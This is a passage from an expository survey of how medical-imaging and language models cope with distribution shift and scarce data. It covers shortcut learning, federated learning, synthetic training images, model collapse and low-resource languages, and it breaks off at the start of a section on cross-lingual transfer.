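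Testing at another hospital may miss some shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, about as well in the other dataset as in their own. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both datasets, a model can use it and still pass the outside test. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model could learn to detect the tube and score well at every hospital, yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

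Methods that remove information about the source cannot fix data like these, because the source and the diagnosis are the same variable. The problem has to be addressed during collection. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports DeGrave and Janizek's advice that every institution in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* also supports more careful collection. It used classifiers that each respond to one kind of shortcut, and found that image sharpness and contrast could separate the classes in COVIDx, a popular open dataset compiled by computer scientists. The same test found no such shortcut in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

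### How much accuracy models lose

The COVID-19 models are unusually bad examples. *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Musa, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) covered 50 studies from 2020 to 2025 and found performance losses of 10% to 25% when models were applied to patients from an unfamiliar population. Methods for reducing the loss, mostly domain adaptation and transfer learning, improved performance by 5% to 15%, but Musa and colleagues note that external validation did not back up those gains.

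Some recent models lose much less. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies published between 2022 and 2025. A chest CT classifier's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 on outside data. A commercial system for prostate cancer fell from 0.95 to 0.91, but its detection rate only fell from 96% to 95%. A model for finding multiple sclerosis lesions fell from 0.95 to 0.93, though it scored only 0.84 on outside data when its training set had no generated images. Six studies are too few to give a typical figure, and Musa and colleagues selected papers specifically about population shift, which may have favoured large losses.

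A score on outside data also depends on how clear the cases are. Chen and colleagues' childhood pneumonia model had AUCs 5% to 11% higher on an outside set from the World Health Organization than on images from its own study. They attributed the difference to the labels, because human readers had agreed with each other on more of the outside images. A team that tests only on clear cases could therefore overestimate its model's robustness.

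### Fairness corrections at a new hospital

A model can infer demographic attributes from chest X-rays. If a disease is more common in one group in the training data, the model can use group membership as a shortcut and miss more cases in the other groups. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, with six chest X-ray datasets from around the world.

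Algorithms that correct for these shortcuts reduced the differences in error rates between groups, while keeping overall performance high, when tested on new patients from the training distribution. At new hospitals, however, the models that had been fairest on those patients were often no longer the fairest. Models whose internal features contained less demographic information tended to do better there.

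One likely reason is that the correction balances errors for a particular mix of patients, machines and disease rates, and that mix changes at a new hospital. A developer choosing between corrected models could therefore check how well a simple classifier predicts sex or race from each model's features, as well as how their error rates compare. This check needs demographic records from the training hospital but no data from the new one.

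Broad pre-training has not removed the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a leading chest X-ray model on five public datasets from several countries. The model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients, and the differences between groups were larger than in board-certified radiologists' readings.

### Pre-training on unlabelled scans

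Unlabelled scans are usually much easier to find than labelled ones, which makes self-supervised pre-training the most natural remedy for a shortage of labels. The electrocardiogram study described earlier found this kind of training especially helpful when the new task differed from the old labels. For images, the best-known recipe is REMEDIS, from *Robust and data-efficient generalization of self-supervised machine learning for diagnostic imaging* (Azizi and colleagues, 2023). It works as follows:

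1. Train a network to classify a very large set of ordinary labelled photographs.
2. Continue training on unlabelled medical images with a contrastive loss that matches altered views of the same image.
3. Fine-tune on labelled medical images from the original hospital.
4. At a new hospital, use the network as it is or retrain it on a small number of local labelled images.

Azizi and colleagues tried this on six kinds of medical image. At new sites, REMEDIS needed between 1% and 33% as much retraining data to match an ordinary supervised model retrained on everything available. If the supervised model needed 3,000 labelled scans, REMEDIS would need between 30 and 990. A radiologist who labels 30 scans an hour would spend between 1 and 33 hours on them instead of 100.

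That range is wide, and a small hospital cannot know beforehand where its own task will fall within it. The saving also applies only if someone has already completed the first two steps, which need far more images and computation than the last. A hospital can avoid most of that work by starting from a network that someone else has trained.

Pre-training is less likely to correct a bias in the labelled scans, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found with ordinary photographs. The networks in both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 studies were pre-trained on ImageNet and still learned shortcuts. REMEDIS also pre-trains on medical images, which should give a network better features for recognising disease. But if every labelled COVID-19 case comes from one source, fine-tuning will still reward the network for recognising that source.

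### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathology is a good test of whether larger and more specialised pre-training solves this. Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue with dyes and examine them under a microscope, and the colours vary with the laboratory's chemicals, procedures and scanner. Several groups have pre-trained large networks, known as pathology foundation models, on huge numbers of unlabelled slide images. Other developers then train small classifiers on the features these models produce.

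In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen examined ten public models. They devised an index that is above 1 if a model's features reflect biology more than the medical centre. Only one model scored above 1, and only slightly. The medical centre was easier to predict from the features than the type of cancer was. When classifiers built on the features made mistakes, they tended to confuse an image with images of other cancers from the same centre.

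*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 20 models and 34 medical centres. All 20 models had weaknesses of this kind, though some were much more robust than others. Adjusting the features after training reduced the resulting errors but did not eliminate them.

Self-supervised training does little to stop a model from learning laboratory-specific features. A contrastive loss rewards any feature that helps match two views of the same slide, and the staining is the same in both views unless the developer alters the colours. Adding more slides from more centres would not change what the loss rewards.

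Traces of the hospital in a slide do harm only if they also predict the label in the data used to train the final classifier. This can easily happen when labels are scarce. Suppose a team has 40 labelled slides, with 18 of the 20 cancers from one hospital and 18 of the 20 healthy samples from another. A classifier could label 90% of these slides correctly just by recognising the hospital. If each hospital supplied 10 slides of each kind, recognising the hospital would be no better than guessing. The balanced set costs no more to label, so a team that can choose which slides to send to a pathologist should balance them this way.

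### Training across hospitals without pooling records

Balancing the labels still requires data from more than one hospital, and the obvious approach is to pool their records. In the pneumonia study, a model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two together, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The scores within each hospital were close to those of the models trained there alone. Zech and colleagues found that ranking X-rays only by which hospital they came from gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test, so the higher combined score was mostly due to the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals.

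At the third hospital system, in Indiana, the pooled model scored 0.815, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for the models trained at one site. This suggests that adding data from the second hospital helped. But Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the pooled model's 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885, which includes the better of the two single-site scores.

Combining records is also slow. *Safety challenges of AI in medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes hospitals that use different terms, units and codes for the same thing, and scanners whose settings change the numbers a model receives. Someone has to reconcile these differences before training, and mistakes can hide real patterns or create false ones.

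Federated learning avoids moving the records. Petersen and colleagues list it among the promising ways to obtain large and representative datasets. In its basic form, a central server and K hospitals repeat three steps:

1. The server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model briefly on its own records.
3. The hospitals return only the new parameters, and the server averages them.

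The average gives each hospital a weight in proportion to its number of training examples:

θ_new = Σ_k (n_k / n) · θ_k

Here θ_k is the parameters from hospital k, n_k is its number of examples and n is the total. If each hospital takes a single training step on all its data, the result is exactly the same as one step of ERM on the pooled records. Federated learning therefore lets a model train on more domains and more cases of a rare disease. For example, twenty hospitals with 15 cases each could together train a model on 300.

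Federated training also keeps the weaknesses of ERM. A federated model trained at Mount Sinai and the NIH could still lower its training loss by recognising the hospital, as the pooled model did. The weights can also leave a small hospital with little influence. If a clinic with 1,000 X-rays joined those two, its share of the average would be about 0.6%. The server could give the clinic more weight, but this would make the model noisier, for the same reasons as in importance weighting.

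Federated learning also does not provide labels, so a hospital with an unlabelled archive could contribute to self-supervised pre-training but not to ordinary training on diagnoses. Because nobody sees all the images side by side, problems such as reversed colours or different labelling rules are harder to notice. Automated checks at each hospital may help. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents a free tool that summarises a collection and suggests which X-rays a person should review. Federated learning does not fully protect patients' privacy, since an attacker can sometimes recover information about training examples from the parameters a hospital sends.

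### Regions with little data

Hospitals without digital archives cannot join a federated network. Musa and colleagues found that most studies relied on large public datasets from a few regions, with little data from low- and middle-income countries, and that few used a standardised external test set. Their review covered only papers in English, so it may have missed some local work. The gap affects disease severity as well as pat
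ient demographics, because X-rays from places where people reach a doctor late tend to show more advanced disease than those from countries with regular screening.

In poorer countries, models have been used most for tuberculosis screening, with mixed results. In *Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting* (2021), Qin and colleagues tested five commercial systems on almost 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five did better than the local radiologists, but they did worse on older people and people who had previously had tuberculosis than on others.

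That weakness would matter greatly among former miners in southern Africa, many of whom have lungs scarred by earlier tuberculosis or by silicosis, a disease caused by breathing in mineral dust. *The Case for Local AI Development* argues that systems built for an international market generalise poorly to such patients and that the region should develop its own. Good average accuracy in Dhaka is weak evidence against this argument, because former miners differ from the general population in the same way that lowered accuracy there.

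A local team could take an existing pre-trained network and retrain it on labelled X-rays of former miners, including many with old scars but no active tuberculosis. Without those examples, the model could learn to treat any scar as a sign of disease. The team would still need to set aside about 140 confirmed cases for the final test, along with enough X-rays showing scars but no active disease to measure false alarms.

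## Synthetic data from generative models

A team that cannot find enough X-rays of scarred lungs without active tuberculosis could try to generate them. A generative model learns from real examples and produces new ones, often for a chosen diagnosis, sex or hospital. Generated images already help against adversarial attacks, where the test images come from the same source as the training images. Distribution shift is a harder problem, because the generator may not have been trained on any images from a new hospital.

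### How a diffusion model makes a labelled image

Most recent work on generated medical images uses diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to real images and a network learns to predict that noise. For an image x_0, the version at noise level t is

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise. The number a_t falls from nearly 1 at the first level to nearly 0 at the last, where almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives x_t, t and a description c, such as "tumour, hospital 3". Its loss is the average of

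‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

where ε_θ is the noise it predicts. Generating an image then takes three steps:

1. Choose a description and start from pure noise.
2. Predict the noise and remove part of it.
3. Repeat, often hundreds of times, until a clear image remains.

Different starting noise gives a different image for the same description. The developer uses the chosen diagnosis as the new image's label, so nobody has to label it by hand.

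Unlabelled images can help to train the network too. The developer fills the missing part of the description with zeros, and the network still learns what images from that source look like. A network trained this way can also exaggerate the effect of a description, which researchers call guidance:

ε̂ = ε_none + (1 + w) · (ε_c − ε_none)

The model makes one prediction without the description and one with it. At w = 0, the method uses only the prediction made with the description. A larger w makes the images more typical of their label and less varied.

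### Where new information could come from

The data-processing inequality limits what a generator can add. Let W be a fact about the world, such as how pneumonia looks on a new hospital's scanner. Let D be the scarce dataset and S the images from a generator trained only on D. Then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Everything in S comes from D and random noise, so S cannot reveal more about W than D does. If D contains no information about the new scanner, a million generated X-rays will not supply it.

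The inequality does not cover how well a training algorithm uses the information in D. A network trained with ERM on Waterbirds learns little from the 56 waterbirds on land, although those images show that the background is unreliable. Generating more images of that group would increase its influence on training. This rebalancing resembles importance weighting, except that the extra images vary.

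Rebalancing a dataset with generated images does not add real patients. Suppose a dataset has 100 patients with dark skin, and 10% of dark-skinned patients in the population have an unusual form of a disease. The standard error of that share, estimated from 100 patients, is 3 percentage points. Generating 5,000 more images lowers the apparent standard error to 0.4 points, but the true standard error is still about 3 because the generator learned the share from the same 100 patients.

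A generator can also recombine attributes that appear separately in its training data. If it has learned how tumours look at one hospital and how tissue looks at another, it may be able to generate a tumour in the second hospital's colours. This works only if the disease and the hospital affect an image independently enough for the combination to look right, and the training data may contain no example of the combination to check it against. A generator trained on the COVID-19 datasets described earlier could not have learned which differences came from the disease and which from the source.

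The remaining option is to bring in outside knowledge with a generator pre-trained on other data, E. The limit then becomes I(W; D, E), which can be much larger. A generator trained on data from thousands of hospitals could help with an unfamiliar scanner, but one trained on holiday photographs probably could not.

### Tissue, chest X-rays and skin

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, tested diffusion models on three kinds of medical image. They generated images with the diagnoses in their original proportions, and when they also conditioned on an attribute such as sex or hospital, they generated each of its values equally often. They then trained classifiers on mixtures of real and generated images, using validation results to choose the proportions.

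| | Tissue patches | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training data | Up to 302,436 patches from three hospitals | 201,055 X-rays from CheXpert | 16,530 cases from Hawaii and California |
| Extra unlabelled data for the generator | 1.8 million patches from the same hospitals | None | Photographs from the US, Australia and Colombia |
| Main outside test | A new hospital | 17,723 X-rays from the NIH | 6,639 photographs from Australia |
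| Generated share of classifier's training data | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Relative gain on the outside test | 48.5% in accuracy | 5.2% in AUC | 63.5% in detection of high-risk conditions |

The tissue result comes closest to recombination. The unlabelled patches had a hospital identifier but no diagnosis, so the generator could learn each hospital's staining from them and the appearance of tumours from the labelled patches. In one experiment, Ktena and colleagues limited two of the three hospitals to 100 or 1,000 labelled patches each. Generated images raised accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals and narrowed the gap between the best and worst hospital, with the greatest benefit when there were fewest labels.

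The 48.5% gain at the new hospital, however, was measured against a classifier trained without any altered images. Randomly changing the colours of real patches gave most of that gain without a generator, and the best combination of generated images and colour changes beat colour changes alone by only 3.2%. Colour changes need almost no extra resources, so they are worth trying first. The ordinary classifiers also had no access to the 1.8 million unlabelled patches, and self-supervised pre-training on those patches might have given some of the same benefit.

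The chest X-ray generator was trained without images from the NIH or an unlabelled collection. A classifier trained entirely on its output still did better on NIH X-rays than one trained on the real X-rays, and the difference in AUC between men and women fell by 44.6%. The gain was large for an enlarged heart (21.1%) but marginal for a partly collapsed lung. By the data-processing inequality, the generated X-rays cannot have contained new information about the NIH, but they may have made the existing information easier to learn. The generator also had slightly different data, because it trained on X-rays with uncertain diagnoses that the classifier trained on real X-rays did not use.

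Ktena and colleagues suggest that generated images make a classifier rely less on spurious correlations because they show diseases in a more typical form. Among more than 15,000 real skin photographs, only five showed a melanoma that experts had labelled with high confidence, while the generator could produce many typical ones. They also found that generated images brought the classifier's internal features for different populations closer together than standard image alterations did. But RandAugment, another set of alterations, brought them closer still and yet did worse on the Australian photographs, so closer features alone do not explain the gain from generated images.

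The skin experiment was the strongest test of whether synthetic images help an under-represented group. The classifier had to recognise 27 conditions, including three high-risk cancers. In the most skewed version, the training set had at most 100 images from one sex. Training with synthetic images split equally between the sexes raised the detection rate for high-risk conditions by 27.3% on new American cases and by 63.5% on Australian ones. It also narrowed the gap between men and women in Australia 7.5-fold. Repeating the real photographs of the scarce group gave much smaller improvements.

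Two features of the experiment favoured this result. The sex that was scarce in training was the more common one in the Australian test, so the team had chosen a shift that rebalancing could address. The generator had also trained on unlabelled Australian photographs. A clinic could not do this if no available collection included its future patients. Evidence on skin tone is weaker because the Australian and Colombian data had no skin-tone labels, so the team could measure that gap only on American cases.

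The paper's theory also assumes that images of a given diagnosis and group look the same in training and in use, and that only the frequency of each combination changes. It therefore doesn't cover changes in the images themselves, such as those caused by a new scanner.

### How many synthetic X-rays to add

Khosravi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetically enhanced*, varied the ratio of synthetic to real images and tested the resulting models at other hospitals. They trained a diffusion model on 72,053 chest X-rays from 29,517 CheXpert patients, conditioned on age, sex, race and 14 labels for findings and devices. For each real X-ray, they generated ten synthetic ones with the same patient details and labels, which gave them ten synthetic copies of the dataset. They added between one and ten of these copies to the real data. In a separate experiment, they added the same synthetic images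 to real X-rays from another collection, MIMIC-CXR.

The table gives average AUCs. The MIMIC-CXR column uses the whole dataset for the first two rows and a held-out part for the others.

| Training data | CheXpert test | MIMIC-CXR | Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real CheXpert | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.739 |
| Real CheXpert plus ten synthetic copies | 0.804 | 0.770 | 0.756 |
| Real MIMIC-CXR | 0.758 | 0.790 | 0.784 |
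| Real MIMIC-CXR plus ten synthetic copies of CheXpert | 0.801 | 0.796 | 0.791 |

Ten synthetic copies raised the CheXpert model's AUC by about 0.02 everywhere, including at the two outside institutions. The largest gains were for conditions that affected fewer than 5% of patients. The generator had trained only on X-rays taken with the beam entering from the front, yet AUC also rose by 0.014 on those taken from the back, compared with 0.020 on those taken from the front. The team reports that all these differences were statistically significant, but the tests compared resampled versions of the test data and did not measure variation between training runs.

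Synthetic X-rays were less useful than real ones image for image. A classifier trained only on synthetic X-rays needed twice as many images to match one trained on the real dataset when tested on CheXpert, and three times as many when tested on MIMIC-CXR and Emory. Adding the real dataset to the synthetic data always improved performance.

The last two rows show how a hospital might use synthetic images to share what its records contain. Adding one synthetic copy of CheXpert to the MIMIC-CXR training data raised the AUC on CheXpert patients from 0.758 to 0.793, above the 0.782 of the model trained on real CheXpert X-rays. At Emory, which supplied neither dataset, even ten copies raised the AUC by only 0.007. The synthetic images mainly carried information about the institution they came from, as the data-processing inequality would suggest.

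On Emory, the model trained on real MIMIC-CXR data also scored higher (0.784) than the one trained on CheXpert plus ten synthetic copies of it (0.756). The comparison is uneven because MIMIC-CXR had about two and a half times as many real X-rays, and its findings occurred together in patterns more like Emory's. The same automatic tool labelled all three datasets, so a new hospital with its own labelling rule would be a harder test.

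Generating one copy took about 137 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so ten copies took nearly 1,400 hours, plus 336 to train the generator. Some teams could probably gain more by spending the money for this computing on another hospital's records. The multiple sclerosis model described earlier suggests that a larger benefit is possible, but one such result is not enough to show when a team should expect it.

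### Generated images against retrieved ones

An imported generator draws on its original training data, so an alternative is to find relevant real images in those data. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION-2B, a web collection of about two billion captioned pictures. For each of five classification tasks, they generated one set of images of each class and retrieved another from LAION-2B, searching by class names in the captions or by similarity between pictures and text. They removed copies of test images and filtered both sets in the same way.

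Geng and colleagues then fine-tuned a CLIP model on each set. In recognising aircraft types, 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. Retrieved images did at least as well as generated ones on every task, and on some, including ImageNet, generated images lowered accuracy. Generating more images than were retrieved did not close the gap. The researchers attribute the gap partly to visual flaws such as blurring and partly to wrong details, which matter when two aircraft differ only slightly.

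The CLIP model had already trained on the retrieved images as part of LAION-2B, but its accuracy still rose by nearly 18 points when it trained on them again. The gain from targeted synthetic images may therefore come largely from the targeting. A fair test of a generator should compare its images with equally targeted real ones, where possible.

Retrieving the generator's training images often isn't possible in medicine. Privacy rules may allow a hospital to release a generator or its synthetic images but not the patients' scans. A team that owns the scans can retrieve them, but it would already be using them. Public web images are a poor substitute. Geng and colleagues cite a study that adapted Stable Diffusion to real medical images and trained a classifier on its output, which beat a classifier trained on medical images retrieved from LAION. Because the generator had learned from additional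 medical images, the result shows the value of relevant data more than the value of generation.

In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a case where synthetic images helped more under a distribution shift than on the ordinary test. They trained classifiers only on synthetic versions of ImageNet, made with three generators and 54 combinations of settings, and fitted a power law relating the loss on real test images to the number of training images. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the loss fell more slowly with added synthetic images than with added real ones. On sketches and other renditions, it could fall faster with synthetic images, and with enough of them a classifier could overtake one trained on real photographs.

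A likely explanation is that the synthetic images add coverage from the generator's own training data. ImageNet contains few drawings, whereas the web images used to train Stable Diffusion include many, and its output may carry over some of what it learned from them. That would agree with the earlier experiments on adding renditions to CLIP's training set. Drawings would then be in distribution for the generator, though still out of distribution for the ImageNet classifier trained on its output.

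The results depended heavily on the generator's settings. Strong guidance produced images that a classifier could easily recognise but were too alike, while weak guidance produced varied images that sometimes failed to show the right object. The best results came from images that were moderately recognisable and moderately varied, and the default settings gave poor scaling. Fan and colleagues found synthetic images most promising when a team has fewer than about 500,000 real ImageNet photographs, when the test differs strongly from the training data, or when real images are also available. A set of 500,000 photographs has about 500 per class, far more than many medical teams have for a rare disease.

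### Databases made by a program

A generator can be written by hand instead of learned from real examples. Companies rarely publish their relational databases, which are collections of linked tables such as customers, products and purchases, so models meant to work on any database have had few to train on. *PLUREL* (Kothapalli, Ranjan et al., 2026) creates synthetic databases with a program based on the researchers' assumptions about how databases work.

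The program first randomly chooses which tables link to which. It then links individual rows, so that one customer may have many purchases and another few. Finally, it fills in the values using randomly chosen cause-and-effect rules, including trends and cycles over time. Changing a single random seed produces a different database.

This let the team vary the number of databases and the amount of data separately. They pre-trained a model on every combination of 8 to 1,024 databases and 0.5 to 32 billion table cells. The best loss followed a power law in each quantity, provided the other was large enough. Increasing only one eventually made the loss worse, because the model either overfit to a few databases or saw too little data from each. On real databases, models trained on 8, 16 or 32 synthetic ones did worse as the number of cells grew. A medical team that generates many variations on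 a few patients could have the same problem, although this experiment did not test images.

The team then tested transfer to six real databases on subjects such as online shopping and motor racing. Models that used real data trained on five of the databases and predicted outcomes in the sixth.

| Pre-training data | Classification, average AUC | Prediction of numbers, average R² |
|---|---|---|
| Five real databases | 69.2% | 22.6% |
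| Synthetic databases only | 68.5% | 15.2% |
| Synthetic, then five real databases | 70.4% | 25.7% |

Training on synthetic databases alone nearly matched training on real ones for classification but did much worse for predicting numbers. Training on both was best on average and improved results on 14 of the 18 tasks. The largest loss was on predicting which advertisements users would click, where the AUC fell from 54.7% to 47.9%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Kothapalli and colleagues suspect that such losses occur because their synthetic tables lack text and column meanings. The study is encouraging for fields where people understand the general structure of their data but cannot easily share examples of it.

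### Wrong labels and missing features

A generator can produce an image that does not show the condition in its label. Ktena and colleagues asked three dermatologists to assess 488 generated skin photographs each, and the dermatologists judged only half good enough for a diagnosis. In that half, their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time. Other dermatologists' first diagnoses matched their colleagues' combined opinion on 54% of real photographs. The diagnosable generated images were therefore about as recognisable as real ones, but the training set also included images that were not good enough to diagnose.

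Synthetic X-rays can also have a subtler fault, which is that they exaggerate signs of disease. Khosravi and colleagues compared guidance levels by training classifiers on synthetic X-rays generated at each level and testing them on both synthetic and real X-rays.

| Guidance, w | AUC on similar synthetic X-rays | AUC on real X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.802 | 0.797 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.741 |
| 7.5 | 0.984 | 0.698 |

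With strong guidance, the classifier learned signs that were obvious in the synthetic images but less useful in real patients. A large gap between a classifier's scores on synthetic and real images is an easily measured sign that the generator represents its labels unrealistically. A classifier trained on real images scored 0.805 on the same real X-rays.

Very small datasets can cause a similar fault. *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation* (DuMont Schütte, Hetzel and colleagues, 2021) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older method in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. For chest X-rays and brain scans of 32 by 32 pixels, results were stable down to about 3,000 images per class but got substantially worse somewhere between 3,000 and 1,500. With very few images, the generator began to mark the classes in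 unrealistic ways. Diffusion models may need fewer images. *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* (Khosravi, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which newer generators learned a useful representation of a group from as few as 20 examples, but only when the rest of the dataset was large.

A generator may also leave out the cases a team most needs. GANs tend to produce only a few kinds of image. Diffusion models usually cover more variety, but Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative Models for Medical Image Creation and Translation* that these models take much more computation. Fan and colleagues concluded that some ImageNet classes scaled badly mainly because the generators could not generate them. In medicine, a generator might always make a rare tumour look like a common one. An average quality score could hide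 this, so a specialist should look at generated images from each rare group separately.

Filtering removes some bad images. Geng and colleagues kept only the 30% of images in each class that best matched the class name according to CLIP. A medical team would need a filter that already recognises the disease, and a filter trained on the same scarce data would tend to keep typical cases and discard unusual ones. Labels in the original data can also be wrong, and the generator will learn those errors.

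### Copied patients and leaked tests

A generator may reproduce a training image, most likely when the same image or description appears many times in the training set. This threatens privacy because a scan can identify a patient even without a name, for example through the shape of the face in a brain MRI. Khosravi, Purkayastha and colleagues recommend removing duplicates, comparing generated images with the training set and considering differential privacy, which limits how much any one patient can affect the generator. Ktena and colleagues still list memorisation of rare conditions as an unsolved problem. A copied image improves robustness no more than repeating the original would, so the generator may add little variety for rare conditions, where it is most needed.

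Copied information can also inflate test results. In the experiment that added synthetic CheXpert images to real MIMIC-CXR ones, the AUC rose by 0.070 on CheXpert patients whose X-rays were used to train the generator, but by only 0.043 on other CheXpert patients. Khosravi and colleagues interpret the difference as leakage. A team should therefore set aside its test patients before training the generator, not just before training the classifier. Even the other CheXpert patients came from the same source as the generator's training images, so the gains on MIMIC-CXR and Emory are better evidence of robustness.

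Generated images can still help find shortcuts. Khosravi, Purkayastha and colleagues describe how researchers used a diffusion model to remove chest tubes from X-rays of collapsed lungs, then tested existing classifiers on the edited images. If a classifier no longer detects the collapsed lung, it was probably relying on the tube. The test works only if someone already suspects the shortcut and the edit leaves the lung unchanged.

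### Training on earlier generators' output

Errors can build up when each new generator trains on images from the previous one. Khosravi, Purkayastha and colleagues, citing work by Shumailov and colleagues, warn that repeating this, usually more than three times, can reduce variety and quality, which researchers call model collapse. If 1% of images show a rare feature and each generator trains on 100 images from the one before, the chance that none of those images shows the feature is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Once one generator has lost the feature, later ones cannot recover it.

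*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) studied training each new generator on the real data plus the output of all earlier generators. Keeping the earlier data helps because errors otherwise add up across generations. Suppose a generator only has to learn the average brightness of a type of image, and brightness varies between images with variance σ². The first generator learns the average from n real images, with an expected squared error of σ²/n. If every later generator trains only on n images from the previous one, each adds another σ²/n, so the expected squared error after ten generations is 10σ²/n.

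If each generator instead trains on all the images so far, the newest batch is only 1/k of the data in generation k and adds an error of σ²/(n·k²). The total can never exceed

(σ²/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = (π²/6) · σ²/n ≈ 1.64 · σ²/n

Keeping the real images stops the error from growing without limit, but the error remains higher than the σ²/n from the real images alone. Accumulation therefore prevents collapse in this example without making the synthetic images useful.

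A hospital that trains one generator on its own records and keeps those records faces little risk of model collapse. The risk is greater for a shared archive to which many teams add unmarked synthetic images, because later teams may train their generators on these images as if they were real. Ktena and colleagues recommend tagging every synthetic image that enters a database, which would let later users tell synthetic images from real ones.

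## Low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little digital text, speech or labelled data available for training, although it may have millions of speakers. Hausa, one of the most widely spoken languages in Africa, is an example. Using a language model in Hausa involves two distribution shifts. The first is between languages, because most of the model's training text is in English and other languages. The second is within Hausa, because the available digital text differs from the way people write and speak every day. Text in other languages can help with the first shift, but the second usually requires different Hausa text.

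### How text is distributed across languages

In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted almost 2,500 languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled data each had. They counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues and used the number of Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text.

| Class | Data available | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
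|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text, almost no labels | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | A strong web presence, too few labels | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Much unlabelled text, fewer labels than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
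| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much data exists for it. Joshi and colleagues compare two official languages. One had 29 million native speakers, 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogued datasets, while the other had 18 million native speakers, 5,500 articles and 2 datasets.

*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of 30 languages, treats these classes as stale because several languages have gained much more digital text since 2020. It relies more on a five-level scale from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages. The scale counts tools such as fonts, spellcheckers and translation systems, but 28 of the 30 languages fall in its top two levels, so it hardly separates them. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, also say that sorting languages by data alone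 can mislead, and they found wide disparities even within the same group.

Counting text directly avoids some of these problems. For *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) gathered text in 1,572 languages from 24 public sources and measured it in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes as units.

| Tokens available | Languages |
|---|---|
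| 100,000 | 1,329 |
| 1 million | 252 |
| 10 million | 167 |
| 100 million | 48 |
| 1 billion | 28 |

(The last four rows also require 500,000 tokens for testing.) Newer collections include more languages but are still very uneven. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports that in MADLAD-400, a web collection covering over 400 languages, even Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili each have less than 0.3% as many tokens as English.

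### The texts that exist and everyday use

Bible translations are the main reason so many languages in Chang and colleagues' collection reach 100,000 tokens. A model trained on such a text learns the vocabulary and style of scripture, and a test on held-out verses would not measure how well it handles a message to a clinic. Speech data have the same problem. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes one collection of nearly 700 languages taken from Bible recordings and another of over 4,000 languages that is mostly religious. People reading scripture aloud rarely hesitate, interrupt themselves or mix in words from another language.

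Social media can be just as narrow a source. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. All but one of the Hausa and Swahili datasets collected by native speakers drew on Twitter. None of the Hausa text was in Ajami, the Arabic-derived script that some people use to write the language.

UbuntuGuard, one of the audited datasets, shows how much a change in the kind of text can lower the quality of machine translation. UbuntuGuard machine-translated conversations and policy documents from English, using the same procedure for every language. It scored the translations automatically and set 70 as the lowest acceptable score.

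| | Conversations | Policy documents |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 93.31 | 66.37 |
| Swahili | 96.99 | 93.30 |

Switching from conversations to policies lowered the Swahili score by less than 4 points and the Hausa score by 27. The drop was much larger in Hausa, the language with less data, but two languages and one procedure are thin evidence, and the automatic score may be less reliable for Hausa. The formal text was harder to translate here, so a developer can't assume that only everyday language will cause trouble. However, the conversations were computer-generated, and real ones might have been harder.

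### How one language helps another

Cross-lingual transfer means that training on one language improves a model in another. It can happen at several stages:

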